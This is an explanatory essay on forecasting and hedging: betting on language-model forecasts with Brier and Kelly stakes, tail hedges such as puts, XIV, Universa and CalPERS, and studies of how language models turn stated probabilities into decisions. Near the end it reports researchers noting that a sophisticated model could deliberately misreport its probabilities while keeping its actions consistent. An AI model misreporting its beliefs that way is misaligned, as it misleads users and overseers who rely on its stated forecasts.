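More generally, suppose the true chance lies a share β of the way from the price to the forecast. Then

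expected profit = 2β(p − q)² and expected score advantage = (2β − 1)(p − q)².

The forecaster needs a β above one half to score better than the market, but any β above zero brings a profit before costs. In the example, β is one quarter, so the forecaster makes a profit before costs despite scoring worse than the market. This is possible because a forecaster who exaggerates every disagreement with the market can still be on the right side of the price.

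When a bettor makes several bets, their sizes can determine whether the bettor profits on average. Suppose five unrelated contracts each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if they win. The forecaster gives the first an 80% chance, which is correct, and gives each of the other four a 52% chance when the true chance is 40%. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market because the one large correction outweighs the four small errors. If the bettor puts $1 on each contract, the average result is a 60-cent gain on the first and a combined 80-cent loss on the others, for a net loss of 20 cents. If the bettor instead divides the same $5 in proportion to the gaps between forecast and price, nearly $4 goes on the first contract, and the average profit is about $2.16.

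Gu and colleagues prove a similar identity for every proper score, each with its own way of sizing bets. For the logarithmic score, the bets are proportional to ln p − ln q. They also prove that any essentially different strategy will lose money on average in some case where the forecaster beats the market. This second result adds little for a single yes/no contract, because the bettor has only two sides to choose from and any bet on the better side has a positive expected profit. It matters more when an event has three or more outcomes.

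### A better forecast that loses with Kelly stakes

The paper gives an example with three outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The squared distances from the true chances add up to 0.98 for the market and 0.92 for the forecaster, so the forecaster has the better expected Brier score. A Kelly bettor, who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would spend 64% of the money on A, 32% on B and 4% on C. With $1, that buys 0.8 contracts on A, 3.2 on B and 0.4 on C. The average payout is

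0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = $0.72,

so the bettor loses 28% on average. Under the Brier rule, the bettor would sell 0.32 contracts on A, buy 0.44 on B and sell 0.12 on C. This gains an average of 22.4 cents on A, breaks even on B and loses 8.4 cents on C, for a profit of 14 cents. The identity gives the same total, with about 6 cents from the score advantage and 8 cents from the divergence.

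The forecast is more accurate than the market's but still far from the truth, since it gives a 4% chance to an outcome that happens 80% of the time. The example is therefore about being more accurate than the market, and does not show that Kelly stakes fail for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. When prices add up to $1, a Kelly bettor with the true probabilities never loses money on average, and here would turn $1 into about $6.50 on average.

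The result also depends on judging the forecaster by the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's expected penalty is 2.73 and the market's is 2.09, so the market is the better forecaster. Kelly stakes multiply the bettor's money by p/q for the outcome that occurs, so the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth exactly equals the forecaster's expected advantage over the market in logarithmic score. A forecaster who beats the market on the logarithmic score will therefore make money on average with Kelly stakes, before costs. The danger is choosing a forecaster by the Brier score and then sizing the bets by the Kelly rule, which corresponds to the logarithmic score.

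### Eighteen models and 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues then tested several strategies on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 models, counting some models more than once because they ran with different prompts. Each model had forecasts for at least 600 finished events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulated bettor traded at the actual buying and selling prices, but the researchers assumed that its bets would never move those prices.

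Five of the 18 had significantly better Brier scores than the market, which shows that recent general models can forecast more accurately than market prices. The table gives the simulated returns of these five, and of GPT-5.5 under one prompt, on a fixed budget. "Kelly-like" divides the budget in proportion to (p − q)/(1 − q), without reinvesting winnings. "One bet per event" bets only on the outcome in each event where the forecast and the market price differ most.

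| Model and prompt | Advantage in Brier score | Brier stakes | Kelly-like stakes | Equal stakes | One bet per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +39% | +15% | +9% | +9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | +12% | +2% | −19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +28% | +12% | +2% | −9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +27% | +11% | +4% | −13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +26% | +18% | +6% | −33% |
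| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +17% | +8% | +4% | −4% |

Brier stakes did best for all six, by a wide margin. The Kelly-like stakes also made money in every row, though less, so it is a little strong for the paper to call Brier betting the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into profit. For the other 12 entries, Brier stakes returned between −7% and +7%. Only one of those results, a 7% loss for Gemma 4 31B, had a margin of error that excluded zero, and only barely.

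The identity shows how far the models overstated their disagreements with the market. Dividing a model's profit by twice its divergence gives its average β, weighted toward larger disagreements. This average was between 72% and 87% for the five models that beat the market. It was 26% for GPT-5.5 (B), which was enough for a 17% return even though the model scored worse than the market. An adviser could have improved that model's probabilities by moving them about three-quarters of the way back to the market price.

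When bettors used full Kelly stakes and reinvested their winnings after each bet, 17 of the 18 lost everything. The other, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about 1,250%, with a margin of error that ran from almost total loss to a gain of more than 200 million percent. Gu and colleagues blame forecast errors, because the Kelly rule sizes bets as if every disagreement with the market were a true advantage, and one large loss can wipe out the gains from many bets.

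The paper's formula may also be at fault. It sets the Kelly stake at |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bettor's money and allows borrowing if this exceeds 100%, which a correct Kelly stake never does. The formula is right for Yes contracts, but for No contracts the divisor should be q. If Yes costs 90 cents and the forecast is 50%, the bettor should put 44% of their money on No, but the formula gives 400%. If the simulation used the formula as printed, borrowing could have caused much of the collapse. Many of the forecasts also concerned the same event at different times, so one surprise could lose a whole run of bets. The test is a good warning against borrowing to bet on a model's forecasts, but a poor guide to how correct Kelly stakes would have done.

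### Better calibration with larger losses

Another part of the study sorted 12 older models by how often they disagreed with the market and how successful they were when they did. The two "conservative" models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, stayed close to the market price, and their bets won about as often after a large disagreement as after a small one. The seven "brittle" models also stayed fairly close, but they won less than 30% of their bets when the gap between their forecast and the price reached 50 points. The three "dispersed" models disagreed with the market more often, and their success fell more gradually as the gap grew.

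| Group | Calibration error | Score advantage over the market | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.014 | +0.001 | +15.8% |
| Brittle | 0.024 | −0.054 | −8.6% |
| Dispersed | 0.082 | −0.120 | −7.2% |

The brittle models had much better calibration and scores than the dispersed ones but lost slightly more. This can happen because calibration is measured across all of a model's forecasts, while its return depends mostly on the few that disagree strongly with the market price. A model that copies the market 95% of the time and is badly wrong the other 5% can have a small calibration error and still lose nearly every large bet.

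The 1.4-point difference in return is too small to show that better calibration makes losses worse. The standard errors for individual models in these two groups range from 1.7 to 4.5 points, and each model's return is from the proper strategy that suited it best. The best-calibrated group also made the most money. The safer conclusion is that calibration alone is a poor guide to whether to bet on a model's forecasts.

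Gu and colleagues also invented four kinds of forecaster and gave them all the same Brier score. When that score was better than the market's, stakes based on the Brier score earned the most for every kind. When it was worse, stakes based on the logarithmic score lost the least, because they grow more slowly as the forecast moves away from the market's. A user who doesn't know whether a model can beat the market therefore has a reason to limit bets on the forecasts that differ most from the market's.

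### Twenty-six days with real money

The researchers also gave Gemini 3 a $200 Kalshi account for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the system updated its forecasts and adjusted its bets based on the gap between its forecasts and the market prices. It often sold before the event was over, so its success depended partly on predicting the next price rather than the outcome.

The account grew to $360.67, a gain of 80%, after $26.31 in fees. The system traded in 129 markets and won about half its bets. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

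One of its bets shows that an advantage can come from checking dates. In April, traders could bet on whether the American president would sign any executive orders in a particular week. The market price implied a 66% chance. Gemini 3 lowered its forecast to 31% because an order in the news had been signed the Saturday before, just outside the period. It bought "No" contracts at 37 cents, the president signed nothing, and the account made $19.23, about an eighth of its total profit.

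A trial this short can show that the strategy works in practice, with real fees and with orders that other traders don't always fill, but not how much it would earn in a normal year. A few trades made most of the difference, and bets on the same week's news can win or lose together. The annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, was 3.35. With 26 independent, normally distributed daily returns, its standard error would be about 3.8, so the true ratio could be zero. The paper gives a narrower 90% interval, from 0.9 to 6.1, but an investment with a ratio of 0.9 is still very different from one with a ratio of 6.1.

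The bets were also tiny. An order for a few dozen contracts hardly moves the price, but a fund with $20 million would soon use up the offers at good prices.

### Limited losses

All these bets had a known worst case. A contract pays $1 or nothing, so someone who buys it without borrowing can lose only the price but can gain much more. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, when the market price implied 98%. A No contract cost 5 cents and paid $1. If more than two inches had fallen, the bettor would have lost 5 cents per contract, however hard it rained. We can therefore learn about the size of bets from these tests, but very little about fat-tailed losses.

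The algebra does extend to open-ended payouts. Let X be the payout, c the price of a contract that pays it, and m the forecaster's estimate of the average payout. Someone who buys 2(m − c) contracts makes a profit of

[(c − X)² − (m − X)²] + (m − c)²,

whatever X turns out to be. But the forecaster now has to estimate an average payout instead of a probability, and if X has a fat tail, the average score advantage settles as slowly as the average profit.

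For the firm with an α of 1.16 and a 1% chance each year of losing more than £1 million, cover for the part of its losses above £1 million is worth £62,500 a year on average. An AI adviser that has the 1% right but assumes an α of 3 would value the cover at £5,000. If a yes/no contract on the same event implied a 1% chance, the adviser would not recommend a bet, and its user would lose nothing. But if someone offered the user £30,000 a year to provide the cover, the adviser would recommend accepting. The user would then lose an average of £32,500 a year, but would have a 90% chance of facing no claims in the first ten years.

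## What buying and selling protection has cost

The user in the last example who sold cover too cheaply would probably have collected premiums for ten years before a loss exposed the mistake. People who sell protection against stock-market crashes often have the same experience. Buyers pay small amounts for years and occasionally collect a large sum. Market records cover both sides, but most of the people who publish those records also sell hedges or alternatives to hedges.

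### Put options and their price

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. If the strike is K and the market price on that date is S, the put pays K − S or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-month put with a strike of 95 costs 0.50. The put pays 15 if the index ends the month at 80, and nothing if it ends at 96.

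Suppose the index has a 2% chance each month of falling to 80, and the put otherwise expires worthless. The average payout is 0.30, so the buyer loses an average of 0.20 a month. Over a year, the buyer spends 6 and has a 78% chance of getting nothing back. At a fair price of 0.30, the buyer would break even on average but still lose money in most years.

In practice, protection usually costs more than its fair price. The VIX index uses option prices to estimate how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next month. The IMF's *Volatility Strikes Back* (2018) notes that expected swings were larger than actual ones before February 2018, and that sellers of VIX futures earned the difference.

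Three sources show what regular put buying has cost by comparing holding the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with and without puts. Advisor Perspectives' *Are Puts Efficient at Protecting Downside Risk* (2019) covers 1996 to 2014, Klement's *Against Cassandras* covers the years since 2004, and Advisor Perspectives' *Who Wants Protection Like This* (2022) covers a single bad year.

| Period | Puts bought | Return with puts | Return without |
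|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 to June 2014 | 5% below the market | 2.5% a year above cash | 5.8% a year above cash |
| Since 2004 | 5% below, monthly | 6.6% a year | 9.2% a year |
| Since 2004 | 10% below, quarterly | 7.0% a year | 9.2% a year |
| Year to November 2022 | 5% below, monthly | about −17% | −15% |

The last row shows that puts can pay nothing even when share prices fall a long way. If the index drops 4% every month, one-month puts with strikes 5% below the market never pay, and the investor loses 39% in a year plus the cost of the puts. Longer puts can fail when the index rises before it falls. If someone buys a one-year put with a strike of 95 when the index is at 100, and the index rises to 120 and then drops to 96, the investor has lost a fifth of the peak value and the put pays nothing.

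Roni Israelov's *Pathetic Protection*, a study published by the investment firm AQR, compared buying puts with owning fewer shares. From 1996 to 2014, an investor with 36.5% in shares and the rest in cash would have earned the same return as one who held only shares, protected with puts. In the worst 1% of 250-day periods, the protected portfolio lost at least 32.1% from peak to trough, compared with 20.9% for a mix of shares and cash. It rose more in good times because, according to a digest by Wiggins (2019), it was still much more exposed to the market.

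Israelov found that puts did better in one case, when a very large crash came before the option expired. Tail hedges are meant for such crashes, so an investor who would be ruined by a sudden 40% fall may still want puts, even if someone who only dislikes losses should sell some shares instead.

The same Advisor Perspectives article reports a study by Campbell Harvey and colleagues covering 1985 to 2018. A strategy of always holding short-dated puts returned 42.4% on average during the eight worst falls, −14.2% in normal times and −7.4% overall, before trading costs. In *Tail Risk Hedging* (2020), AQR prefers trend-following, which means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling across many markets. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return fire up the black swan*, AQR found that puts did best in short shocks but fell behind in bad periods lasting more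 than about three years. AQR sells trend-following funds, so it gains if investors accept this conclusion.

### The collapse of XIV

In Taleb's simplified version of XIV, described earlier, a seller of protection earns 1 − x² on a day when the market moves by x standard deviations. His two example weeks have the same average move but different average squared moves.

| Daily moves | Average move | Average squared move | Seller's result |
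|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | (5 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | 3.57 | (6 × 1) − 24 = −18 |

The seller's weekly result is 7 minus the sum of the squared moves, so the seller needed to know whether the average *squared* move would be below 1.

The real XIV was a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse. It is described in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that took its facts from the investors' complaint, as courts do at that stage of a case. Each day, XIV moved by about the same percentage as an index of VIX futures, in the opposite direction. If the futures rose 10%, the note lost about 10%, so its loss on a single day was proportional to the rise, not to the square of the rise.

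Over several days, the note's return also depends on the squares of the futures' moves. Suppose the futures rise 25% and then fall 20%, returning to where they started. The note loses 25% and then gains 20%, and ends 10% down. In general, if the futures rise by a fraction r and then return to their old level, the holder loses a fraction 2r²/(1 + r) of the investment. Taleb was therefore right that a forecast of the average was not enough, though his formula describes a different contract, a variance swap. Credit Suisse warned in its prospectus for the exchange-traded notes (ETNs) that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero".

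On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell 4.1%. The calculated value of XIV, a Credit Suisse note, dropped from $108.37 to $72.59 during normal trading, and to just over $4 within 15 minutes of the close, a total fall of 96%. Credit Suisse had the right to end the note after a one-day fall of 80%, and did, paying holders $5.99 per note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion. The Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) puts XIV's fall at 84%, but gives the same main cause.

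The cause was forced buying. A fund with $100 million that bets against the futures holds a short position of $100 million. If the futures rise 30%, the fund has $70 million left but its position has grown to $130 million, so it must buy $60 million of futures to bring the position back down to $70 million. After the same rise, a $100 million fund that doubles the futures' daily gains must also buy $60 million. Both kinds of fund bought at the same time of day, which pushed the price up and forced them to buy more. In one minute, traders exchanged about 116,000 contracts, roughly a quarter of the whole market.

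The complaint alleges that a 4% fall in shares would normally have raised the futures by 15–25%, but they rose by nearly 100%. Someone who had forecast the fall in shares exactly, and used past data to estimate the rise in the futures, would have expected XIV to lose about a fifth of its value.

The investors accuse Credit Suisse of causing the collapse on purpose to make a profit. The appeals court revived part of their case, and in March 2026 they filed Cohen Milstein's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). They estimate that XIV would have recovered to about $30.88 by 6 March 2018 if the bank had not ended it. The SEC (2021), the American securities regulator, found that the index behind XIV froze for parts of an hour during the collapse, which left holders with a published value that was too high. The index company paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying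 the findings.

### A hedge that failed in a severe fall

Taleb's account of Morgan Stanley's 2007 hedge, mentioned at the start, includes a diagram of how such a position works. Suppose an index of property prices starts at 100, and the buyer of protection buys a put with a strike of 100 and sells two others, with strikes of 80 and 60. The results below exclude what the puts cost.

| Index falls to | Put bought at 100 | Put sold at 80 | Put sold at 60 | Total |
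|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +30 | −10 | 0 | +20 |
| 40 | +60 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 | +80 | −60 | −40 | −20 |

The trade is attractive because selling two puts helps pay for the one bought. But the bank has sold protection against the worst case to buy protection against a milder one. An adviser who told the bank only that property prices would probably fall would have been right in every row of the table.

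Taleb cites no company filing or news report for the structure of the trade or the $10 billion loss. The arithmetic is sound, but his story is better treated as an illustration than as a documented history of the bank's position.

### Can a losing hedge raise growth?

Universa, the hedge fund firm that Taleb advises, argues in a research note (Universa, 2017) that put buyers should judge a hedge by whether it raises the whole portfolio's compound growth rate. A hedge can do this even if it makes no money on average, because large losses do disproportionate harm to compound growth. After a 50% loss, for example, an investor needs a 100% gain to recover.

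Suppose shares gain 12% in nine years out of ten and lose 40% in the tenth. Each year, an investor puts 3% of the portfolio into a hedge that returns nothing in a normal year and a multiple of its cost in a crash.

| Portfolio | Normal year | Crash year | Average return | Compound growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | +12% | −40% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| With a hedge that pays 10 times its cost | +8.6% | −11.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
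| With a hedge that pays 5 times its cost | +8.6% | −26.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

The hedge in the second row breaks even on average, so it slightly lowers the portfolio's average return, but it raises compound growth by more than a percentage point. In the third row, the hedge is overpriced and growth falls. The hedge leaves growth unchanged when its payout is about 6.9 times its cost, at which point it loses 31% of its cost on average. Universa's argument is therefore mathematically correct, but whether it applies depends on the hedge's price. A similar Universa model, with 97% in shares and 3% in insurance, assumes that the insurance returns 0% on average, whereas AQR's evidence is that ordinary puts do much worse.

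Universa's published results are strong. Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy, You’d Be Sleeping at Night* (2020) reports a client letter about a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33% in Universa's hedge and the rest in the S&P 500. The portfolio gained 0.4% in March 2020, when the index lost 12.4%, and had grown 11.5% a year since March 2008. In a second letter, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Universa Debunks CalPERS’ Defense of $1 Billion Tail Hedge Miss* (2020), Universa put the advantage over the index at 3.6 percentage points a year. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* reports that by early 2023 the firm was reporting 11.8% a year over 15 years for a portfolio with 2% in the hedge, compared with 9.6% for the index.

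Universa calculated the best-known figure, a return of 3,612% in March 2020, on the capital needed to hold its positions that month, which leaves out what clients had paid in earlier years. The return does not apply to the whole 3.33%. If it did, the example portfolio would have more than doubled in a month. To end March up 0.4%, the portfolio needed a gain of only about 3.7 times the 3.33%.

Universa's 15-year figure also assumes that clients top up the hedge every quarter after losses and move gains into shares. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) points out that replacing a 3.33% stake every quarter could cost up to four times that amount a year if the options kept expiring worthless.

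AQR did not test Universa's portfolio, so its results for standard puts don't refute Universa's. Universa buys options that pay only in more extreme falls, and it also sells options. But an ordinary user can't copy those trades from a client letter. Universa's 15-year record began just before the 2008 crisis and includes the 2020 crash, and it is a small sample for a strategy that earns nearly all its money in crashes. Some of the firm's loudest critics have their own interests, including Boaz Weinstein, who objected to how it calculates returns and runs a competing tail hedge.

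### CalPERS stops paying

In 2017 the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), America's largest pension fund, hired Universa and another firm, LongTail Alpha, to protect some of its shares. *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020), a Bloomberg story on Advisor Perspectives, reports that Universa's hedge covered at most about $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in shares. In the year to June 2019, the two hedges reduced the fund's return by about $140 million, including $25.7 million in fees.

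CalPERS's new investment chief, Ben Meng, decided to end both its Universa and LongTail hedges. The Universa hedge was gone by January 2020 and would have paid more than $1 billion that March. CalPERS still had the LongTail hedge, which made several hundred million dollars according to Bloomberg, or perhaps $150–175 million according to Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS’ Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind*.

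The missed payout doesn't prove the decision was wrong. A $1 billion payout covers about seven years of costs at $140 million a year, so the hedge would have been good value if such crashes came every five years and poor value if they came every twenty. The payout was small beside the fund's losses, which reached $67 billion at one point. In CalPERS's *April 20 2020 Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), a committee member reported that the fund's consultants, asked to ignore hindsight, had called the exit prudent. But one of those consultants had warned in 2019 that such hedges, though they do badly in normal markets, could gain 1,000% in a crash.

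Meng and Universa's chief operating officer disagreed about the price of protection. Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s* gives figures from both.

| Who gave the estimate | Yearly cost of protecting $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Dean Curnutt, whose firm designs hedging strategies | $5 million |
| Universa, for the CalPERS hedge | $10–15 million |
| Universa's general estimate, as told to Bloomberg | $17 million |
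| Meng | $30–50 million |

Neither Meng, who was defending a decision, nor Universa, which was selling a product, was a neutral source. Publicly available data can't settle the matter, because nobody has disclosed how much LongTail's hedge covered.

Meng said that the fund's alternatives, including long-term government bonds and a different mix of shares, had offset $11 billion of losses in March 2020. Taleb replied that the same strategy would have cost $30 billion in earlier years. Neither figure comes with enough detail to check. Sources told Institutional Investor that accounting was part of the problem, because CalPERS had treated the premium as a management fee and compared the hedge with the fund's ordinary benchmark. On that basis, a hedge looks like a bad investment in every calm year, even when it is working as intended.

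### Before recommending a hedge

An adviser needs a current quote from a seller, because cost estimates for the same kind of protection can differ tenfold. The adviser can then compare the quote with the expected payout, or find the tail index at which the protection stops being worthwhile, as in the earlier insurance example.

The AI system must also check the contract against the losses that would hurt the user. Someone who fears a slow decline over three years should not rely on one-month puts. Someone who would be ruined by a 60% fall in property prices should not buy a hedge that stops paying at 40%.

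A hedge is worth less if the seller may fail in the crash it covers. The BIS notes that buyers of exchange-traded notes take on the issuer's credit risk as well as market risk. If a seller has a 1% chance of failing in a normal year but a 30% chance in a crash, the adviser should reduce the expected payout by 30%, because the user will claim only in a crash.

The user also has to keep paying for protection. If a crash has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 35% chance of none in ten years. At Universa's estimated cost of 1.7% a year, someone protecting $100,000 would have paid about $17,000 over those ten years without a payout. A user who is likely to stop buying protection after five years may do better with fewer shares and more cash, an approach that needs no renewal.

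### When many users get the same advice

A hedge that suits one user can become a bad choice if a million people buy it. Meng doubted that the options market could protect more than $10 billion of shares for CalPERS. If an AI adviser told a million users with $50,000 each in shares to buy the same puts, they would be trying to protect $50 billion, and sellers would raise their prices. In the growth example, a hedge that pays ten times its cost helps the user, but if its price doubles, it pays only five times its cost and leaves the user worse off than no hedge.

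Heavy demand for protection can also deepen the fall it is meant to protect against. Dealers who sell protection often limit their own risk by selling shares or share futures as the market drops. The BIS found signs of this on 5 February 2018, when dealers who had sold VIX futures to the funds bet against share futures and pushed share prices down further. The funds were small, with about $4 billion between them at the end of 2017, but they had to trade in the same direction at the same time. They followed fixed rules rather than AI advice, so the episode shows how crowding works but not how large the effect of shared advice would be.

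The developer of a widely used adviser could add up the protection the adviser tells users to buy and compare the total with what the market can supply. The developer could also avoid giving everyone the same trigger, such as "sell if the index falls 10%", which would send them all to the market at once. Users who build up cash gradually before a crash don't need to find a buyer or a seller during it.

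## Experiments on how language models move from belief to recommendation

An AI adviser can have an accurate probability and a fair quote for protection and still recommend the wrong action. It may change the probability once it reads what is at stake, or choose an action that the probability doesn't support. Yamin and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a student at risk of dropping out, measured these two failures separately in October 2026. Researchers usually call a model's stated probability its "belief", and here the word refers only to the model's output.

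### The same evidence with different stakes

Yamin and colleagues took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and turned each into a short description. They first gave a model the description with no mention of actions or costs and asked for the probability of the event. They averaged five such answers to get the model's reference belief. In a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same description with a decision attached and asked for both a probability and an action.

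Only the stakes and the wording changed. Five pairs of costs set the threshold for acting at about 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%, and each pair appeared in eight framings. These are three of the framings with the threshold at 9%.

| Framing | Choice |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100, or bear a loss of 1,100 if the event happens |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens, or decline |
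| Fee | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |

Buying the insurance, placing the bet or taking the conditional fee makes money on average if the event has more than a 1-in-11 chance. With two attempts at each question, there were 16,000 prompts for each prompting method.

The first failure, belief distortion, is the average gap between the reference belief and the probability stated alongside the decision. Some gap would appear even if the stakes had no effect, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ_C with the stakes and σ_A without them, chance alone produces an average gap of about

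√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The researchers removed this noise by subtracting its square from the square of the measured gap, then taking the square root. If both standard deviations were five percentage points, for example, the noise would be 4.4 points, and a measured gap of 20 points would leave an excess of 19.5.

The second failure is choosing an action that goes against the belief stated in the same answer. A model can avoid this failure and still make the wrong choice. Suppose it gives an event a 10% chance, then learns that acting needlessly means a loss of 2 and missing the event means a loss of 10. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 17%, so the model should not act. If it instead raises its probability to 30% and acts, the action agrees with the new belief, and only the first measure detects the mistake. The model has in effect counted the loss from a missed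 event twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold. The study measured the size of these shifts but not their direction, so it can't show whether models tend to inflate the chance of events that would cause large losses.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the kind an organisation might run on its own computers to keep its data private. When they gave only an answer, every model contradicted its own stated belief in a quarter to a half of its decisions, and the larger ones did little better. The stakes also shifted their beliefs by 16 to 24 percentage points more than noise alone would.

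Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut contradictions to 5–8% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models, but reduced them much less for the others. It also did not reliably stabilize the models' beliefs, which still moved by 10 to 27 points when the models reasoned, with or without a worked example.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that each paired a model's own reference belief with the action that follows from it. They never used the real outcomes as training targets, so the training aimed to make a model's actions consistent with its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were accurate. One version learned to give only an answer, and another learned to write out the calculation.

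The answer-only version improved on the original in every comparison, and its beliefs moved by only 2 to 12 points. Writing out the calculation reduced contradictions to below 2% for the same three models, as long as the framing had appeared in training.

On unfamiliar subjects, the answer-only models applied the costs about as well as before, but their beliefs shifted two to three times as much. Their beliefs stayed steady when the framing was unfamiliar, but they misapplied the costs more often. When the training had left out a whole type of framing, such as both bets and trades, these models contradicted themselves in 16–43% of decisions. Three of the six models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such framings than they had before training, when they used reasoning alone. Real protection can take the form of options, credit lines or spare generators, so a model trained only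 on insurance policies may handle the same decision poorly in another form.

### When a cost is missing

In another test, half of the prompts omitted one or both costs and included an irrelevant sentence to keep the length the same. One prompt about a machine that might fail gave the cost of buying insurance needlessly, but replaced the cost of an uninsured failure with a statement that going uninsured "adds 4 forms to the case file". As in the student's case, the right response is to give a probability and say which cost is missing, without making a recommendation.

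Before training, models that gave only an answer correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11–43% of cases. Always answering "enough information" would have been right half the time. Reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none got above 87%. After training on short answers, five of the six models reached at least 93%, and the best reached 99.7%.

The same trained models still chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models in a routed system. The first model gives a probability and checks whether any cost is missing. If one is, the model identifies it and stops. Otherwise, it passes the case to a second model, trained only on complete decisions, which produces its own probability and action. For five of the six pairs, this system was correct from start to finish in 88–99% of cases and beat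 every alternative. For the smallest Gemma, it came within two percentage points of the first model alone.

The check for missing costs would be valuable in a system that advises on extreme losses, but this version only tests whether two numbers are present. The bakery owner in the earlier example might give the cost of an ordinary price spike and forget that a larger one would close the business. The first model could still pass the case on as complete, because both numbers would be there.

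### Stronger models

Results from small models may not hold for the best ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions per case, three about likelihood and 13 about what to do.

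Smolin and Wilder reduced each case to a single number, the inferred belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. A single plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a strong model for its probability therefore reveals most of what guides its decisions.

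They also framed the same decision as an instruction to act above a stated probability, as a pair of costs, and as a bet, with thresholds from 5% to 33%. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, but such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models. The contradictions that Yamin and colleagues found may therefore matter mainly to organisations that have to use small models.

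A model can apply a steady decision rule and still give unsteady probabilities. Smolin and Wilder had two less capable models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about each case several times from scratch. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow, so two users with the same question could get different forecasts.

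A model's stated probabilities can also omit information that it uses to make decisions. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions used information that its probabilities did not contain. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues turned this idea into a test that requires no assumption about how the model weighs different mistakes. They applied it to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnosis tasks with 200 patients each.

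In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's stated probability left out some information that its decision reflected. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis by 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. For heart disease, the reduction was 10–22%. The decisions generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama clearly broke this pattern, on one task.

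This gives users a modest reason to ask for a recommendation as well as a probability. The researchers say their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could keep its false reports and its actions consistent.

### What reasoning changes

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. "Belief" has a different meaning here, namely the model's internal representation of its position in the grid. The researchers estimated this belief from the model's internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best move under the estimated belief.

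Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. The estimated beliefs became vaguer during reasoning. In positions kept out of the training data, the researchers could read off the model's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Reasoning seemed to bring actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs sharper, much as it did for the larger of Yamin and colleagues' untrained models.

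The size of the improvement is doubtful. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for the two stages, so the gaps are not strictly in the same units. The values fitted before reasoning also predicted only 29% of moves in new positions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

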